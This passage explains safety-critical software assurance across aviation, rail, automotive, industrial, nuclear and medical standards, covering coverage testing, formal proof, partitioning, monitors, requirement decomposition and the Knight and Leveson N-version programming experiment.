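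Most of the gaps were in code for handling errors, such as faulty sensor readings, because the first round of tests included no sensor faults. The testers had also forgotten a case in which the satellite entered one mode with its solar panels already open. The specification did not mention some of the untested features, including a check for impossible voltage readings. One function that limited the satellite's magnetic steering was unnecessary because another part of the program did the same job.

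Most of the additional tests showed that the software worked, but the second round also exposed several errors:

- **Solar panels.** An early version of the program stored 1 when the panels were open. A later version recorded each of the four panels separately, so the value for fully open became 15, but parts of the program still looked for 1. They therefore used the wrong figures for how the satellite's mass was distributed. The effect was too small for anyone to notice in the simulations.
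- **Sun sensors.** If one sensor gave bad data, the program ignored all of them. This was reasonable during a brief interruption, but a permanent fault in one sensor would have made the others useless.
- **Magnetometers.** An invalid choice between the two magnetic sensors crashed the program, because the code meant to handle the mistake was itself faulty.

Finding the gaps and designing the additional tests took about 40% of the total testing time. Dupuy and Leveson concluded that MC/DC had found important errors and had not been much harder to achieve than decision coverage. The comparison with decision coverage may not hold for other programs, because only 11% of the decisions in this one had more than one condition. The programmers had instead nested simple decisions, a style that Dupuy and Leveson considered more error-prone.

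The study is better evidence for measuring coverage than for MC/DC in particular. Dupuy and Leveson describe one problem that only MC/DC revealed, and it would have done no damage. Decision coverage could also have exposed the solar panel error, although they point out that this depended on the code having an "or" where a similar decision had an "and". The magnetometer error was in code that the first tests had never run, so even statement coverage would probably have drawn attention to it. The study also did not compare MC/DC with spending the same time reading the code or writing more tests from the specification. Dupuy and Leveson acknowledge that one program can't settle the matter. Whether Level A software has fewer faults in service than Level B software is a separate question that needs evidence from many programs.

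### Replacing tests with proof

A mathematical proof can cover all the combinations that MC/DC leaves out. RTCA and EUROCAE published DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, together with DO-178C. Formal methods describe requirements or programs in a precise mathematical language and use logic to prove things about them. Before the supplement was published, researchers at the University of York and the company QinetiQ had studied how to argue that a proof can be at least as convincing as the tests it replaces. The group that wrote the supplement considered their work.

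For the cabin valve, an engineer would write the requirement as a formula, "close if and only if A and (B or C)". A tool would then search for a combination of values where the formula and the code disagree. If the code were "(A and B) or C", the tool would report that they disagree when the aircraft is on the ground and the switch is on. If the tool shows that no such combination exists, the code meets the requirement in all eight cases. For longer decisions, the tool can often use the rules of logic to rule out huge numbers of combinations at once.

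The supplement keeps the objectives but lets a team satisfy some of them in a different way. Holloway and Graydon found that the same three Level D objectives for high-level requirements apply with or without it. A team still has to show that these requirements are accurate, consistent and traceable, and that they comply with what the aircraft's designers asked for. Writing them in a formal language makes this easier because the language is unambiguous and a tool can check the requirements.

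Proof can replace more work at the higher levels, particularly tests of individual functions against their low-level requirements. The method has to be sound, which means it never reports a property as proved when it could be false, and the team must justify every assumption behind the proof. Structural coverage measures which code the tests have run, so it can't show whether a set of proofs is complete. The team instead has to show that the proofs cover every requirement, that the requirements describe everything the code should do, and that the code contains nothing unintended.

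Some tests remain necessary even after a team has proved properties of its source code. The proof doesn't cover compiler errors, so the team must either show that the compiled program keeps the proven properties or test it. The team must also run the program on the real computer, because a proof usually assumes that the processor, memory and sensors work as described.

DO-178C allows formal methods but, as Quéré and Baufreton note, doesn't recommend them even at Level A, whereas the railway standard highly recommends them at its strictest level. DO-178C doesn't recommend them because it sets objectives and leaves the choice of methods to the developer. A company with engineers who can write proofs may avoid a great deal of testing, while one without them can reach Level A by testing alone. Any company that relies on a proof tool must show that the tool is trustworthy, since a faulty one could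 approve a faulty program.

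## What cars, railways, industry, nuclear plants and medical devices require

DO-178C sets out the results an aviation team must achieve but leaves most of the methods open. The standards for industrial control, railways and cars instead contain long tables showing how strongly they recommend each technique at each assurance level.

CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the European railway software standard EN 50716, includes tables that rate techniques as mandatory, highly recommended, recommended or not recommended, or make no recommendation either way. A team that leaves out a highly recommended technique normally has to record why it chose something else. It also needs a written reason for using a technique that is not recommended. For many tasks the standard lists approved combinations of techniques. If a team uses one of these, the assessor must accept the choice and only checks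 that the team applied the techniques correctly.

### Industrial control

Esper, Nelissen and colleagues (2015), in *How realistic is the mixed-criticality real-time system model?*, describe IEC 61508 as a common base for the car and railway standards. Its third part, IEC 61508-3, covers software. These are some of the techniques in the 2010 edition, where HR means highly recommended, R means recommended and a dash means no recommendation:

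| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional tests against the requirements | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Tests that run every statement | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Tests that take every branch | R | R | HR | HR |
| Tests that achieve MC/DC | R | R | R | HR |
| A restricted subset of the programming language | – | – | HR | HR |
| Formal proof of the program | – | R | R | HR |
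| Statistical testing during validation | – | R | R | HR |

A SIL 1 team can therefore concentrate on testing what the program does, while using a suitable programming language and version control. By SIL 3, a team should also avoid the language features that programmers most often misuse. A restricted subset of C, for example, might exclude some ways of calculating memory addresses. Formal proof and MC/DC are highly recommended only at SIL 4.

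The assessor must also be more independent of the work as the level rises. An independent person is sufficient at SIL 1, but at SIL 4 the assessor must come from an independent organisation.

Few chemical plants need SIL 4 software. IEC 61511, the process-industry version of the standard, tells designers to avoid relying on a single SIL 4 function where they reasonably can. They can usually add another safeguard, such as a relief valve, so that less of the risk reduction depends on the software.

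### Railways

EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 and EN 50657 and covers software for both signalling and trains. National standards bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards. ÚNMS SR's *Railway Applications* (2024), for instance, set that date for withdrawing both older standards in Slovakia. Companies can still reuse software they developed under the older standards.

The standard has five levels, from Basic Integrity up to SIL 4, but only three sets of techniques, because every table has the same entries for SIL 1 and SIL 2, and the same entries for SIL 3 and SIL 4. A company that moves a signalling program from SIL 3 to SIL 4 therefore has no new software techniques to apply, even though SIL 4 allows only a tenth as many dangerous failures. There is a reasonable case for this, since engineers could hardly show that an extra technique had made a program ten times safer.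 CENELEC acknowledges that they cannot prove a fairly complex safety program to be free of faults.

The standard also highly recommends the same 47 documents at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4, including the quality plan and the final assessment report. At Basic Integrity, it highly recommends 19 of them, recommends another 19 and makes no recommendation on the remaining nine, which include the design and test reports for individual components.

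EN 50716 is unusually specific about who may do what. A validator is the person who decides whether the software is fit for its intended use and agrees or refuses to release it. A verifier checks the evidence from each stage of the work. The main rules for these and other roles are:

- **All levels, including Basic Integrity:** A validator or verifier may not write the requirements, design or code. The validator may not be the project manager, and may not report to the designers or programmers.
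- **SIL 1 and above:** Programmers may not act as the tester for components they wrote, though they may test someone else's. The project must also appoint an assessor from outside the project team. The assessor may work for the same company.
- **SIL 3 and SIL 4:** The validator may not report to the project manager. If a validator also does a verifier's work, another validator must review it.

The last of these rules addresses pressure as well as mistakes. A project manager with a delivery date to meet could retaliate against a subordinate who refused to release the software. Boeing's engineers and NASA's Shuttle verifier worked under different rules, but this rule is meant to prevent arrangements like the Shuttle programme office's control of its verifier's budget.

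At SIL 1 and SIL 2, the standard highly recommends following a coding standard, testing each component, testing the performance of the finished software, and tracing requirements through to the code and tests. All of these become mandatory at SIL 3.

Formal proof is recommended at SIL 2 and highly recommended at SIL 3, but even a SIL 4 program can go without it. For testing components at SIL 3 and SIL 4, one approved combination is formal proof, dynamic testing (running the code) and a measure of test coverage. Another replaces the proof with static analysis, in which people or tools examine the code without running it. A team that chooses the second combination does not have to justify omitting formal proof.

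The rules on coverage are similarly flexible. At SIL 1 and SIL 2, the standard highly recommends statement coverage. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, a team measuring coverage of individual components should use branch coverage combined with either condition or data-flow coverage, or path coverage alone. It can also measure coverage after integrating the components. The standard requires a coverage figure but sets no minimum, and it notes that high coverage is usually hard to achieve. An assessor at SIL 4 therefore has to judge whether, for example, 92% is enough, whereas aviation's Level A requires an explanation for every gap.

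EN 50716 also advises against using artificial intelligence in the architecture of SIL 1 to SIL 4 software. A draft amendment is meant to clarify this advice without changing the technical requirements, according to *Railway Applications* (2026), a page from the Estonian standards body EVS.

### Cars

The documents that a carmaker must supply for checking are the same from ASIL A to ASIL D, according to Quéré and Baufreton. What changes is how the team produces and tests the things those documents describe. For a whole system, they contrast the two ends of the scale as follows:

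| Task | ASIL A | ASIL D adds |
|---|---|---|
| Writing requirements | Ordinary language | Semi-formal notation, such as diagrams with defined rules |
| Testing | Tests that cover the requirements | Tests based on interfaces, operating conditions and experience on the road, plus fault injection and tests in vehicles or simulators |
| Analysing failures | A list of how each part can fail and what would follow | Failure rates, and fault trees that work back from an accident to its causes |
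| Outside checks | A review of the hazard analysis | An audit of the process and an assessment of the product and its safety case |

A safety case is an organised argument, with evidence, that the system is safe. In fault injection, testers cause a fault, such as a corrupted value in memory, to see whether the system detects it and responds safely.

Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software. Its 2018 edition uses plus signs for its recommendations, but their meaning is close to the ratings in IEC 61508, so HR and R can stand for them here:

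| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through of the code | HR | R | – | – |
| Inspection of the code | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Statement coverage | HR | HR | R | R |
| Branch coverage | R | HR | HR | HR |
| MC/DC | R | R | R | HR |
| Fault injection in individual units | R | R | R | HR |
| Formal verification | – | – | R | R |

The recommendations for walk-throughs and statement coverage weaken as the ASIL rises because stricter methods replace them. In a walk-through, the author leads colleagues through the code. An inspection follows a set procedure, usually with checklists and assigned roles, and does not depend on the author to point out what matters. Tests that take every branch also run every statement, so a team with full branch coverage gains nothing by measuring statement coverage separately.

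ISO 26262 never highly recommends formal verification of code, even at ASIL D. In this respect it is closer to aviation standards than to IEC 61508, from which it was adapted.

ISO 26262 doesn't specify the quality management that applies below ASIL A, but that management can still be thorough because carmakers have commercial reasons to avoid recalls. At ASIL D, the people who assess functional safety must be independent of the department responsible for the product in management, resources and release authority.

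### Nuclear plants

The nuclear industry sorts a plant's safety functions into three categories, which determine the software standard that applies. Category A functions, such as automatically shutting down the reactor when its coolant gets too hot, play the main part in preventing an accident from having unacceptable consequences. Category B functions support them, and category C functions have an auxiliary or indirect role. IEC 60880 (2006) covers software for category A, and IEC 62138 (second edition, 2018) covers software for categories B and C.

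A category C team still has to plan its quality assurance, control versions, write down the software's requirements and validate the finished system against them. Category B requires more extensive verification and a more detailed record of the design.

For category A, the people who verify the software must have different managers from the people who develop it. The two groups put their exchanges about faults and unclear requirements in writing so that an auditor can review them later. IEC 60880 also favours programs that behave predictably. A typical design repeats the same steps in a fixed cycle and makes little use of interrupts, which are signals that make the processor suspend one task to run another. An interrupt can arrive between any two instructions, so testers have to consider far more possible sequences.

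A reactor protection system often has four channels that measure the same quantities and vote on whether to shut down. If all four run identical software, they could all fail at once, as the Shuttle's primary computers might have done. IEC 60880 therefore requires designers to analyse and defend against common-cause failures in software. One defence is a second shutdown system that uses different measurements and equipment.

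Category A does not guarantee a particular failure rate. British guidance from the 1990s let designers assume no better than one failure in 10,000 demands. That limit would have ruled out a SIL 4 claim for a reactor shutdown program, even one developed under the industry's strictest process, because SIL 4 requires a lower failure rate.

### Medical devices

IEC 62304, which dates from 2006, governs how manufacturers develop software for medical devices. Class C software could contribute to a death or serious injury, class B software could contribute to a less serious injury, and class A software poses no unacceptable risk. When assigning a class, manufacturers must assume that the software will fail, but since an amendment in 2015 they may take safeguards outside the software into account.

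| Task | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write requirements and test the complete software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Describe the architecture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Verify individual units and test them together | No | Yes | Yes |
| Write a detailed design for each unit and its interfaces | No | No | Yes |
| Check units for problems such as memory overflows and poor fault handling, where relevant | No | No | Yes |

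IEC 62304 specifies no measure of structural coverage, even for class C software. The manufacturer decides how much of the code its tests should cover, then has to convince a regulator that the choice was reasonable.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its guidance on software in applications to sell a device, *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), has two documentation levels, basic and enhanced. Innolitics' *2023 FDA Guidance* (2023) notes that these replaced three "levels of concern". The levels determine what a company should send to the FDA, and leave the development method to the company.

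A device needs enhanced documentation if a software failure or flaw could create a situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury. In *Final Guidance*, a 2023 webinar on the new levels, FDA officials gave a forehead thermometer and a hospital ventilator as examples. A wrong temperature reading would not generally create such a risk, so the thermometer needs only basic documentation. The ventilator needs enhanced documentation because a patient could die if it failed to deliver a breath on time. The FDA also recommends the enhanced level for software that checks whether blood is suitable for transfusion, and generally for Class III devices, its highest-risk class. A company that considers basic documentation sufficient for a Class III device can explain why.

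With basic documentation, the FDA receives a summary of the unit tests and the full results of tests on the complete software. Enhanced documentation adds the detailed design and the full plans and reports for the lower-level tests. A company may have to create these documents for its own purposes at either level.

The FDA's levels do not correspond to the classes in IEC 62304, partly because they treat safeguards differently. For example, an infusion pump's software might be able to order a fatal dose that a mechanical limiter makes impossible to deliver. Under IEC 62304, the manufacturer may take the limiter into account, which could lower the software to class A. The FDA considers the risk before any safeguards, so the pump would still need enhanced documentation, and the manufacturer would have to send the FDA a detailed design that IEC 62304 did not require.

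### Software that makes medical devices

Faulty factory software can also make a medical device dangerous. The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software* (2025) covers programs that run production lines, inspect products or keep quality records. It excludes software in the device itself and general office programs such as email.

The guidance divides the functions of these programs by whether they have a high process risk, meaning their failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably makes a device less safe. A company has to consider reasonably foreseeable failures, even if they are unlikely. A power cut is unlikely on any given day, for example, but a factory will probably have one eventually.

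One of the FDA's examples is a program that orders materials and has them delivered to the production line. If a qualified person checks the materials before anyone uses them, a wrong delivery should not make a device unsafe, so the function does not have a high process risk. If the program also checks the materials, the function has a high process risk, even though the ordering code could be identical in both cases.

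The FDA suggests that companies consider scripted testing for high-risk functions. A tester follows written cases with expected results and records the result of each one. For other functions, it suggests unscripted testing, in which the tester decides what to do along the way. There are several kinds:

- In scenario testing, the tester tries realistic sequences of actions without a written test plan.
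- In error guessing, the tester uses experience of past failures to look for likely faults.
- In exploratory testing, the tester starts with broad objectives and pass-or-fail criteria, and chooses each test in light of what the previous ones revealed.

Even when testing is unscripted, the company records what the function is for, the result of the risk analysis, what the tester tried, which problems came up, and why the software is acceptable. It also records who did the testing and when.

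The guidance illustrates this with a spreadsheet that collects and plots data on defective products. Other inspections keep defective products from leaving the factory, so the spreadsheet does not have a high process risk. The tester creates, reads, updates and deletes an analysis, and accidentally types text into a number field. The spreadsheet immediately shows an error. The company adds a rule that the field accepts only numbers, repeats the test and approves the spreadsheet. The record takes up less than a page.

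Unscripted testing saves paperwork and may also find more faults. A tester with a script mostly finds the problems its author thought of, whereas an unplanned slip produced the stray text in the example. But the result depends heavily on the tester, and an auditor can't easily tell whether the tester was thorough. The FDA notes that unscripted testing may suit some high-risk functions better, and that automated scripts may be more efficient for some low-risk ones.

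In February 2026, the FDA replaced the 2025 version of its guidance with *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026). The agency had said it would update the guidance to match new US quality rules, which incorporate the international standard ISO 13485 and had taken effect that month. The new version keeps the risk-based approach and remains a recommendation, so a company can use another method that satisfies the law.

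### What the standards have in common

The French working group that Quéré and Baufreton spoke for has compared these standards since about 2010. In one of its papers, *A cross-domain comparison of software development assurance standards*, Machrouh, Blanquart and colleagues (2012) examined the lowest and highest levels of six standards, which cover aviation, cars, space, industrial processes, nuclear plants and railways. They proposed a tentative ranking of the levels across industries.

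Quéré and Baufreton, who presented the group's findings in 2017, found that all six standards use structural coverage and vary it with the level, and that all require independent checking at the highest level. Depending on the standard, the independent person checks the software, whether the team followed the standard, or both. The group did not include medical devices in this comparison, and IEC 62304 would not have fitted the pattern because it has no coverage requirement.

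The standards differ more in what else changes with the level. In aviation, a higher level adds objectives. In the standards for cars, railways, industrial control and nuclear plants, the process steps stay much the same, but the recommended methods change. These standards also differ in their advice on formal methods.

| Field and edition | Bottom level | Top level |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial control: IEC 61508-3 (2010) | SIL 1: functional tests, with an independent person as assessor | SIL 4: formal proof and MC/DC highly recommended, with an independent organisation as assessor |
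| Railways: EN 50716 (2023) | Basic Integrity: written requirements, tests of the complete software and a separate validator | SIL 4: mandatory coding standard and component tests, and a validator who does not report to the project manager |
| Cars: ISO 26262-6 (2018) | ASIL A: walk-throughs and statement coverage highly recommended | ASIL D: inspections, MC/DC and fault injection highly recommended |
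| Nuclear plants: IEC 62138 (2018) and IEC 60880 (2006) | Category C: written requirements and validation of the finished system | Category A: verifiers with separate managers, and defences against common-cause failure |
| Medical devices: IEC 62304 (2006, amended 2015) | Class A: written requirements and tests of the complete software | Class C: detailed design of every unit, and extra checks on each |

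The bottom rows are not equivalent either. Basic Integrity and medical class A cover software that has little or no effect on safety, while SIL 1 and ASIL A assume that a failure could hurt someone. Carmakers and industrial companies deal with less important software outside their scales.

### Why SIL 4, ASIL D and DAL A are not equal

A supplier that has developed an operating system for trains and wants to sell it to carmakers would benefit if the top safety levels were interchangeable. Quéré and Baufreton thought it feasible to judge whether the top levels for cars, railways, industrial control and nuclear plants are roughly equivalent, because these standards all rely on recommended methods. They left open how any of these levels compares with aviation's Level A.

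The requirements alone don't show whether a SIL 4 railway program or a Level A program is more trustworthy. A SIL 4 team can choose an approved combination of techniques that includes formal proof, which Level A never requires. It can also measure branch and data-flow coverage without achieving MC/DC, which is mandatory at Level A. To judge between them, we would need to know how many faults formal proof prevents compared with MC/DC, and the standards don't give those figures.

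The levels also reflect different ways of assessing risk. As with the cabin valve, a fault that could kill but only in a rare situation may be ASIL B in a car and DAL A in an aircraft, because only the car scheme counts exposure. Esper and colleagues point out that IEC 61508 gives only examples of severity categories, and each project has to define its own. Two companies with SIL 3 software could therefore be guarding against quite different accidents.

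*Criticality categories across safety standards in different domains* (Blanquart, Astruc and colleagues, 2012) compares how industries set these categories. Zeller and colleagues cite it for the finding that industries differ in where they separate acceptable from unacceptable risk, because they define severity and likelihood differently. For random hardware failures, for instance, the usual target for ASIL D is fewer than one per 100 million hours, while aviation's limit for a catastrophic condition is one per billion hours.

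The number of copies in use makes the difference larger. A systematic fault that appears once in 100 million hours of use would appear about once in 83 years in a fleet of 400 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year. In a million cars that each drive 300 hours a year, it would appear three times a year. The cars might still be safer for each person, because each occurrence endangers fewer people than it would in an airliner, but a carmaker cannot assume from such a low rate that its customers will never encounter the fault.

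Whether the system has a safe state matters at least as much. When a problem is detected, a railway signalling computer can turn the signals red to stop the trains, and a reactor protection system can shut the reactor down. SIL limits count only dangerous failures, so a SIL 4 signalling program that stopped trains for no reason every month could still meet its safety target. A flight control program can't make an aircraft safe by shutting down, because an aircraft that loses its controls in the air is already in danger.

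A safe state also allows a simpler design. Quéré and Baufreton note that where one exists, engineers may separate the safety system from the system that runs the equipment. The program that controls a chemical reactor may be large and change often, while a much smaller program shuts the reactor down if the temperature gets too high. Only the smaller program needs the high SIL. The DAL A software in an airliner often has to fly the aircraft and keep it safe at the same time, so engineers apply their strictest methods to a much larger and more complicated program. The same amount of checking per line would probably leave more faults in the larger program.

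Finally, carmakers assign levels to individual requirements, whereas a DAL covers a whole program. A car's brake computer can contain an ASIL D requirement to release the brakes on command and a QM requirement to record how often the driver uses them. "ASIL D software" may therefore mean that the developers met strict rules for only some of what the program does. An aircraft manufacturer that bought an ASIL D component would have to ask which parts of it the ASIL covered, and a carmaker that bought a DAL A component would still have to check that its requirements suited a car.

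## How system design can lower the level a component needs

Designers can lower the level a component needs by limiting the harm it can do, reducing its control over the hazard, or separating it from more critical software. For example, a separate shutdown program keeps a chemical reactor's large control program out of the highest SIL, although the control program is no more reliable than before.

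The program that controls an airliner's cabin air valve illustrates all three. A mechanical stop could limit the harm by keeping the valve from opening far, so that the cabin would lose pressure slowly and the crew would have time to descend. A second device that can close the valve, whatever the program commands, reduces the program's control, which the US military and the launch rule count as a factor in its rating. Separation matters for other software on the same computer, such as a program that logs cabin temperatures. A wrong temperature in the log hurts nobody, but if the logger can overwrite the valve program's memory, it can open the valve.

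The mechanical stop is the easiest of these to defend, because it works even if the software has errors. But it could also keep the crew from opening the valve fully to clear smoke, so engineers must repeat the hazard analysis for the new design before they lower any component's level.

### Partitioning

Airliners traditionally had a separate computer system for each major function, such as the autopilot or the displays. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, explains that a fault in one function seldom spread to another because the systems shared very little. However, a large aircraft could have as many as 50 processors for its major functions, and each needed space, power, cooling and maintenance. Manufacturers have therefore moved towards shared computers that run several functions.

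Faults can spread in new ways when programs share a computer. Graydon and Bate, in *Safety Assurance Driven Problem Formulation for Mixed-Criticality Scheduling*, note that standards typically give software the highest level of any function it implements, unless the developers show that partitioning keeps the functions apart. With good partitions, the temperature logger can stay at Level D on the same computer as a Level A valve program. Partitions can also make an aircraft safer, because without them the cost of Level A work discourages designers from adding useful extras such as continuous self-tests.

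The partitions have to isolate three things:

- **Memory.** The processor has a memory management unit, which checks every attempt to read or write against a table of permitted addresses. A small privileged program called the kernel sets up the table. If the logger tries to write to the valve program's memory, the hardware blocks it.
- **Time.** A logger stuck in an endless loop could keep the processor busy while the valve program waits. ARINC 653, an aviation specification for partitioned systems, gives each partition fixed slots in a repeating cycle. The valve program might get the first 20 milliseconds of every 100 and the logger the next 10, and a timer ends each slot even if the program hasn't finished.
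- **Inputs and outputs.** The logger must not be able to command the valve's motor or block the line that carries the pressure readings.

Rushby's benchmark is that partitions should contain faults as effectively as separate processors with their own devices and dedicated lines. He also gives a version that is easier to test, which requires software in one partition to behave and perform the same whatever the software in the others does. The valve team can then test its program with the other partitions empty, and the results still hold when other companies add their software.

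This version needs an exception for data that programs exchange on purpose, because partitioning does not stop the logger from sending a wrong temperature to a program that requested it. FAA guidance and aviation software standards cover the separation itself, and the receiving program has to check the data. For the same reason, Esper and colleagues recommend one-way messages rather than shared memory.

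Partitioning software needs at least the level of the most critical software it separates, according to the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024). A fault in the kernel could give the logger access to the valve program's memory, and Level D did not require the logger's developers to show that it would do no damage there. A Level A kernel therefore saves money only if it is much smaller than the software whose level it lowers. Developers can keep the kernel small by moving most operating system services out of it and giving each partition its own copy. The hardware needs scrutiny too, because radiation that changes one bit in the memory management unit could redirect a program's memory accesses to another partition.

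Isolating programs in time has become harder with multi-core processors, which run several programs at once on different cores. The cores share memory and internal connections, so a program that always finishes in time on its own may finish late when the other cores are busy. If any of the software is Level A, B or C, the FAA generally expects the manufacturer to identify the ways programs can delay or disturb each other and verify its protection against them. It considers simulations less likely to reveal such problems than tests on the real chip with all the software running, because the chip's internal mechanisms are proprietary. Manufacturers still find this difficult, and *Towards a multi-core certification Job-Aid for AMC 20-193* (Sharp, Standish and colleagues, 2026) describes an aid being developed for certifying such processors.

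### Monitors and backup controllers

A monitor is a simple device or program that watches a complex one and intervenes when it behaves incorrectly. Designers use monitors when the complex program is too large, or changes too often, to develop at the strictest level. Monitors around neural networks work on the same principle.

Esper and colleagues describe three conditions that DO-178C sets for a monitor. The monitor must have the level of the most severe failure it guards against. It must detect the faults it is meant to detect under all necessary conditions. The failure it checks for must not also disable the monitor, so a monitor that checks whether a program is stuck waiting for shared memory cannot depend on that memory.

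The level a monitored program needs depends on what happens when the monitor switches it off. If the aircraft can fly safely without the function, the program may need much less assurance. If losing the function is dangerous, the designers also need a backup controller, which they have to develop to a high level because it is the last protection.

Suppose a complex program adjusts the cabin valve for comfort and fuel economy, while a simple backup can only hold the pressure steady. The cabin is normally at 750 hectopascals (hPa), and passengers are in danger below 600. With the valve fully open, the pressure falls by 10 hPa a second. One switching cycle could go as follows:

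1. The complex program opens the valve fully by mistake. The monitor reads its own pressure sensor ten times a second and takes no action yet.
2. After 10 seconds the pressure reaches 650 hPa, the monitor's threshold. The monitor disconnects the complex program and connects the backup, which takes up to half a second in total. The pressure is now 645.
3. The backup closes the valve, which takes 4 seconds. The leak shrinks steadily, so the pressure falls by another 20 hPa and stops at 625.
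4. The backup brings the pressure back up. The monitor allows the complex program to take over again only above 720 hPa, and only after the program has restarted and passed its checks.

The threshold has to leave the backup enough time. If the team had chosen 620 hPa, the pressure would have fallen to 595 hPa before the valve closed. A threshold set too high would cause needless switches to the backup, which controls cabin pressure less well. The gap between 650 and 720 hPa keeps the system from switching back and forth between the two controllers.

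In this design, the monitor, its sensor, the switch and the backup need the strictest level, and the complex program can have a lower one. The Shuttle's backup software worked on a similar principle, except that the astronauts had to notice the problem and switch to the backup themselves.

A monitor can also be a second complete program. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe the Airbus A310, in which two programs on different processors control the slats and flaps. If their outputs differ by too much for too long, the system disconnects, and the crew can still land safely. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when the programs disagreed. Both systems have a safe response to any disagreement, so they don't need to determine which program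 is right. Both can still fail if the two programs make the same mistake at the same time.

### Splitting a requirement between components

ISO 26262 has formal rules for dividing a safety requirement between two components, which it calls ASIL decomposition. These are the permitted pairs:

| Original requirement | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| ASIL C | B and A, or C and QM |
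| ASIL B | A and A, or B and QM |
| ASIL A | A and QM |

If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the two levels in each pair add up to the original level.

Suppose a power steering motor must never turn the wheels hard unless the driver does, and this requirement is ASIL D. One program could limit the commands it sends to the motor. Another, on its own processor and with its own sensor, could cut the motor's power if the force is too high. If each can meet the requirement alone, the team may develop both to ASIL B, written "ASIL B(D)" to show that the original requirement was ASIL D. The team still has to integrate them to ASIL D, and the limits on random hardware failures stay the same.

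The split is valid only if the two components are sufficiently independent, so two copies of the same program do not qualify. The team has to look for anything that could make both components fail together, such as a shared power supply, sensor, compiler or mistaken requirement. It must then show that no plausible common cause remains, or control each one that does with measures that meet the original ASIL.

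Aviation's equivalent is in ARP4754, an industry guideline for developing aircraft systems. When two independent components must both go wrong to cause a failure condition, it allows these combinations:

| Failure condition | Level if one component can cause it | Levels if two must go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | A and C, or B and B |
| Hazardous | B | B and D, or C and C |

A component needs a higher level than this if its own failure would have serious enough effects. The main difference from the car rules is the lower limit. A carmaker can leave a complex controller at QM if an ASIL D monitor guards it, but an aircraft manufacturer can't assign the controller a level below C if the combined failure would be catastrophic.

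ARP4754 also distinguishes independent functions from independent designs. If two teams write different code for the same requirement, their designs are independent, but a mistake in the requirement would affect both. The requirement therefore still gets Level A treatment, even if the code does not.

IEC 61508 also limits how much combining components can raise the SIL they support. If two components are sufficiently independent and each is good enough for SIL 2 with respect to systematic faults, together they can support SIL 3 at most.

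### What a few shared failures do

Suppose a protection system has two channels, either of which can prevent an accident, and each fails once in 10,000 demands. If their failures are independent, the probability that both fail on the same demand is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or once in 100 million demands.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables the other channel too. With p for the probability that one channel fails and β for the shared fraction, the probability that both fail is:

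βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The shared part is 0.05 × 10⁻⁴, or 5 × 10⁻⁶. The independent part is negligible, at about 9 × 10⁻⁹. The system therefore fails about once in 200,000 demands, 500 times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

The second channel still makes the system 20 times more reliable than a single one. As long as shared failures dominate, the improvement is about 1/β, however reliable the channels are. A third channel with the same weakness would add almost nothing. To reduce the failure rate to once in 50 million demands, the designers would have to ensure that no more than one failure in 10,000 is shared.

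Testing could not confirm such a small fraction, so engineers have to argue for independence mostly from how the channels differ.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, separately written versions of a program vote. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently by asking 27 students, nine at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California, to each write a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile.

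The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million further tests and compared its 241 results per test with those of a trusted version.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while only about 127 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

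About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision their programs used. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two ways this can happen. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them.

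Voting did reduce the failure rate, by a factor of about 17. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three. If the failures had been independent, groups of three would have failed only about once in a million tests. The observed rate is close to what the formula above gives if about 6% of failures are shared.

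Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the programs came from a "casual programming process" with too little testing, and that the problem was too small to allow much variety. They believed a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own six-version experiment, they had found only one identical pair among 82 faults before the programs were accepted.

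Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The 200 tests were an entry check and came after the students' own testing. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and that the UCLA researchers had not tested whether failures were independent. The UCLA specification was longer partly because it prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

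The strongest part of the reply is a replication by a NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly. The team tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that the success of redundant hardware does not automatically carry over to software. In that study, groups of three programs failed about 30 times less often than single programs.

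Both experiments used students and small programs, so their exact ratios may not apply to an aircraft. Knight and Leveson concluded only that engineers should not calculate the reliability of N-version programming as if failures were independent, not that the technique is useless. Michael Lyu, another of the critics, later published new data with Cai and Vouk in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, which still called the correlation of faults debatable. But the critics never showed that a better process makes failures independent, and a designer who wants to rely on independence has to show that it does.

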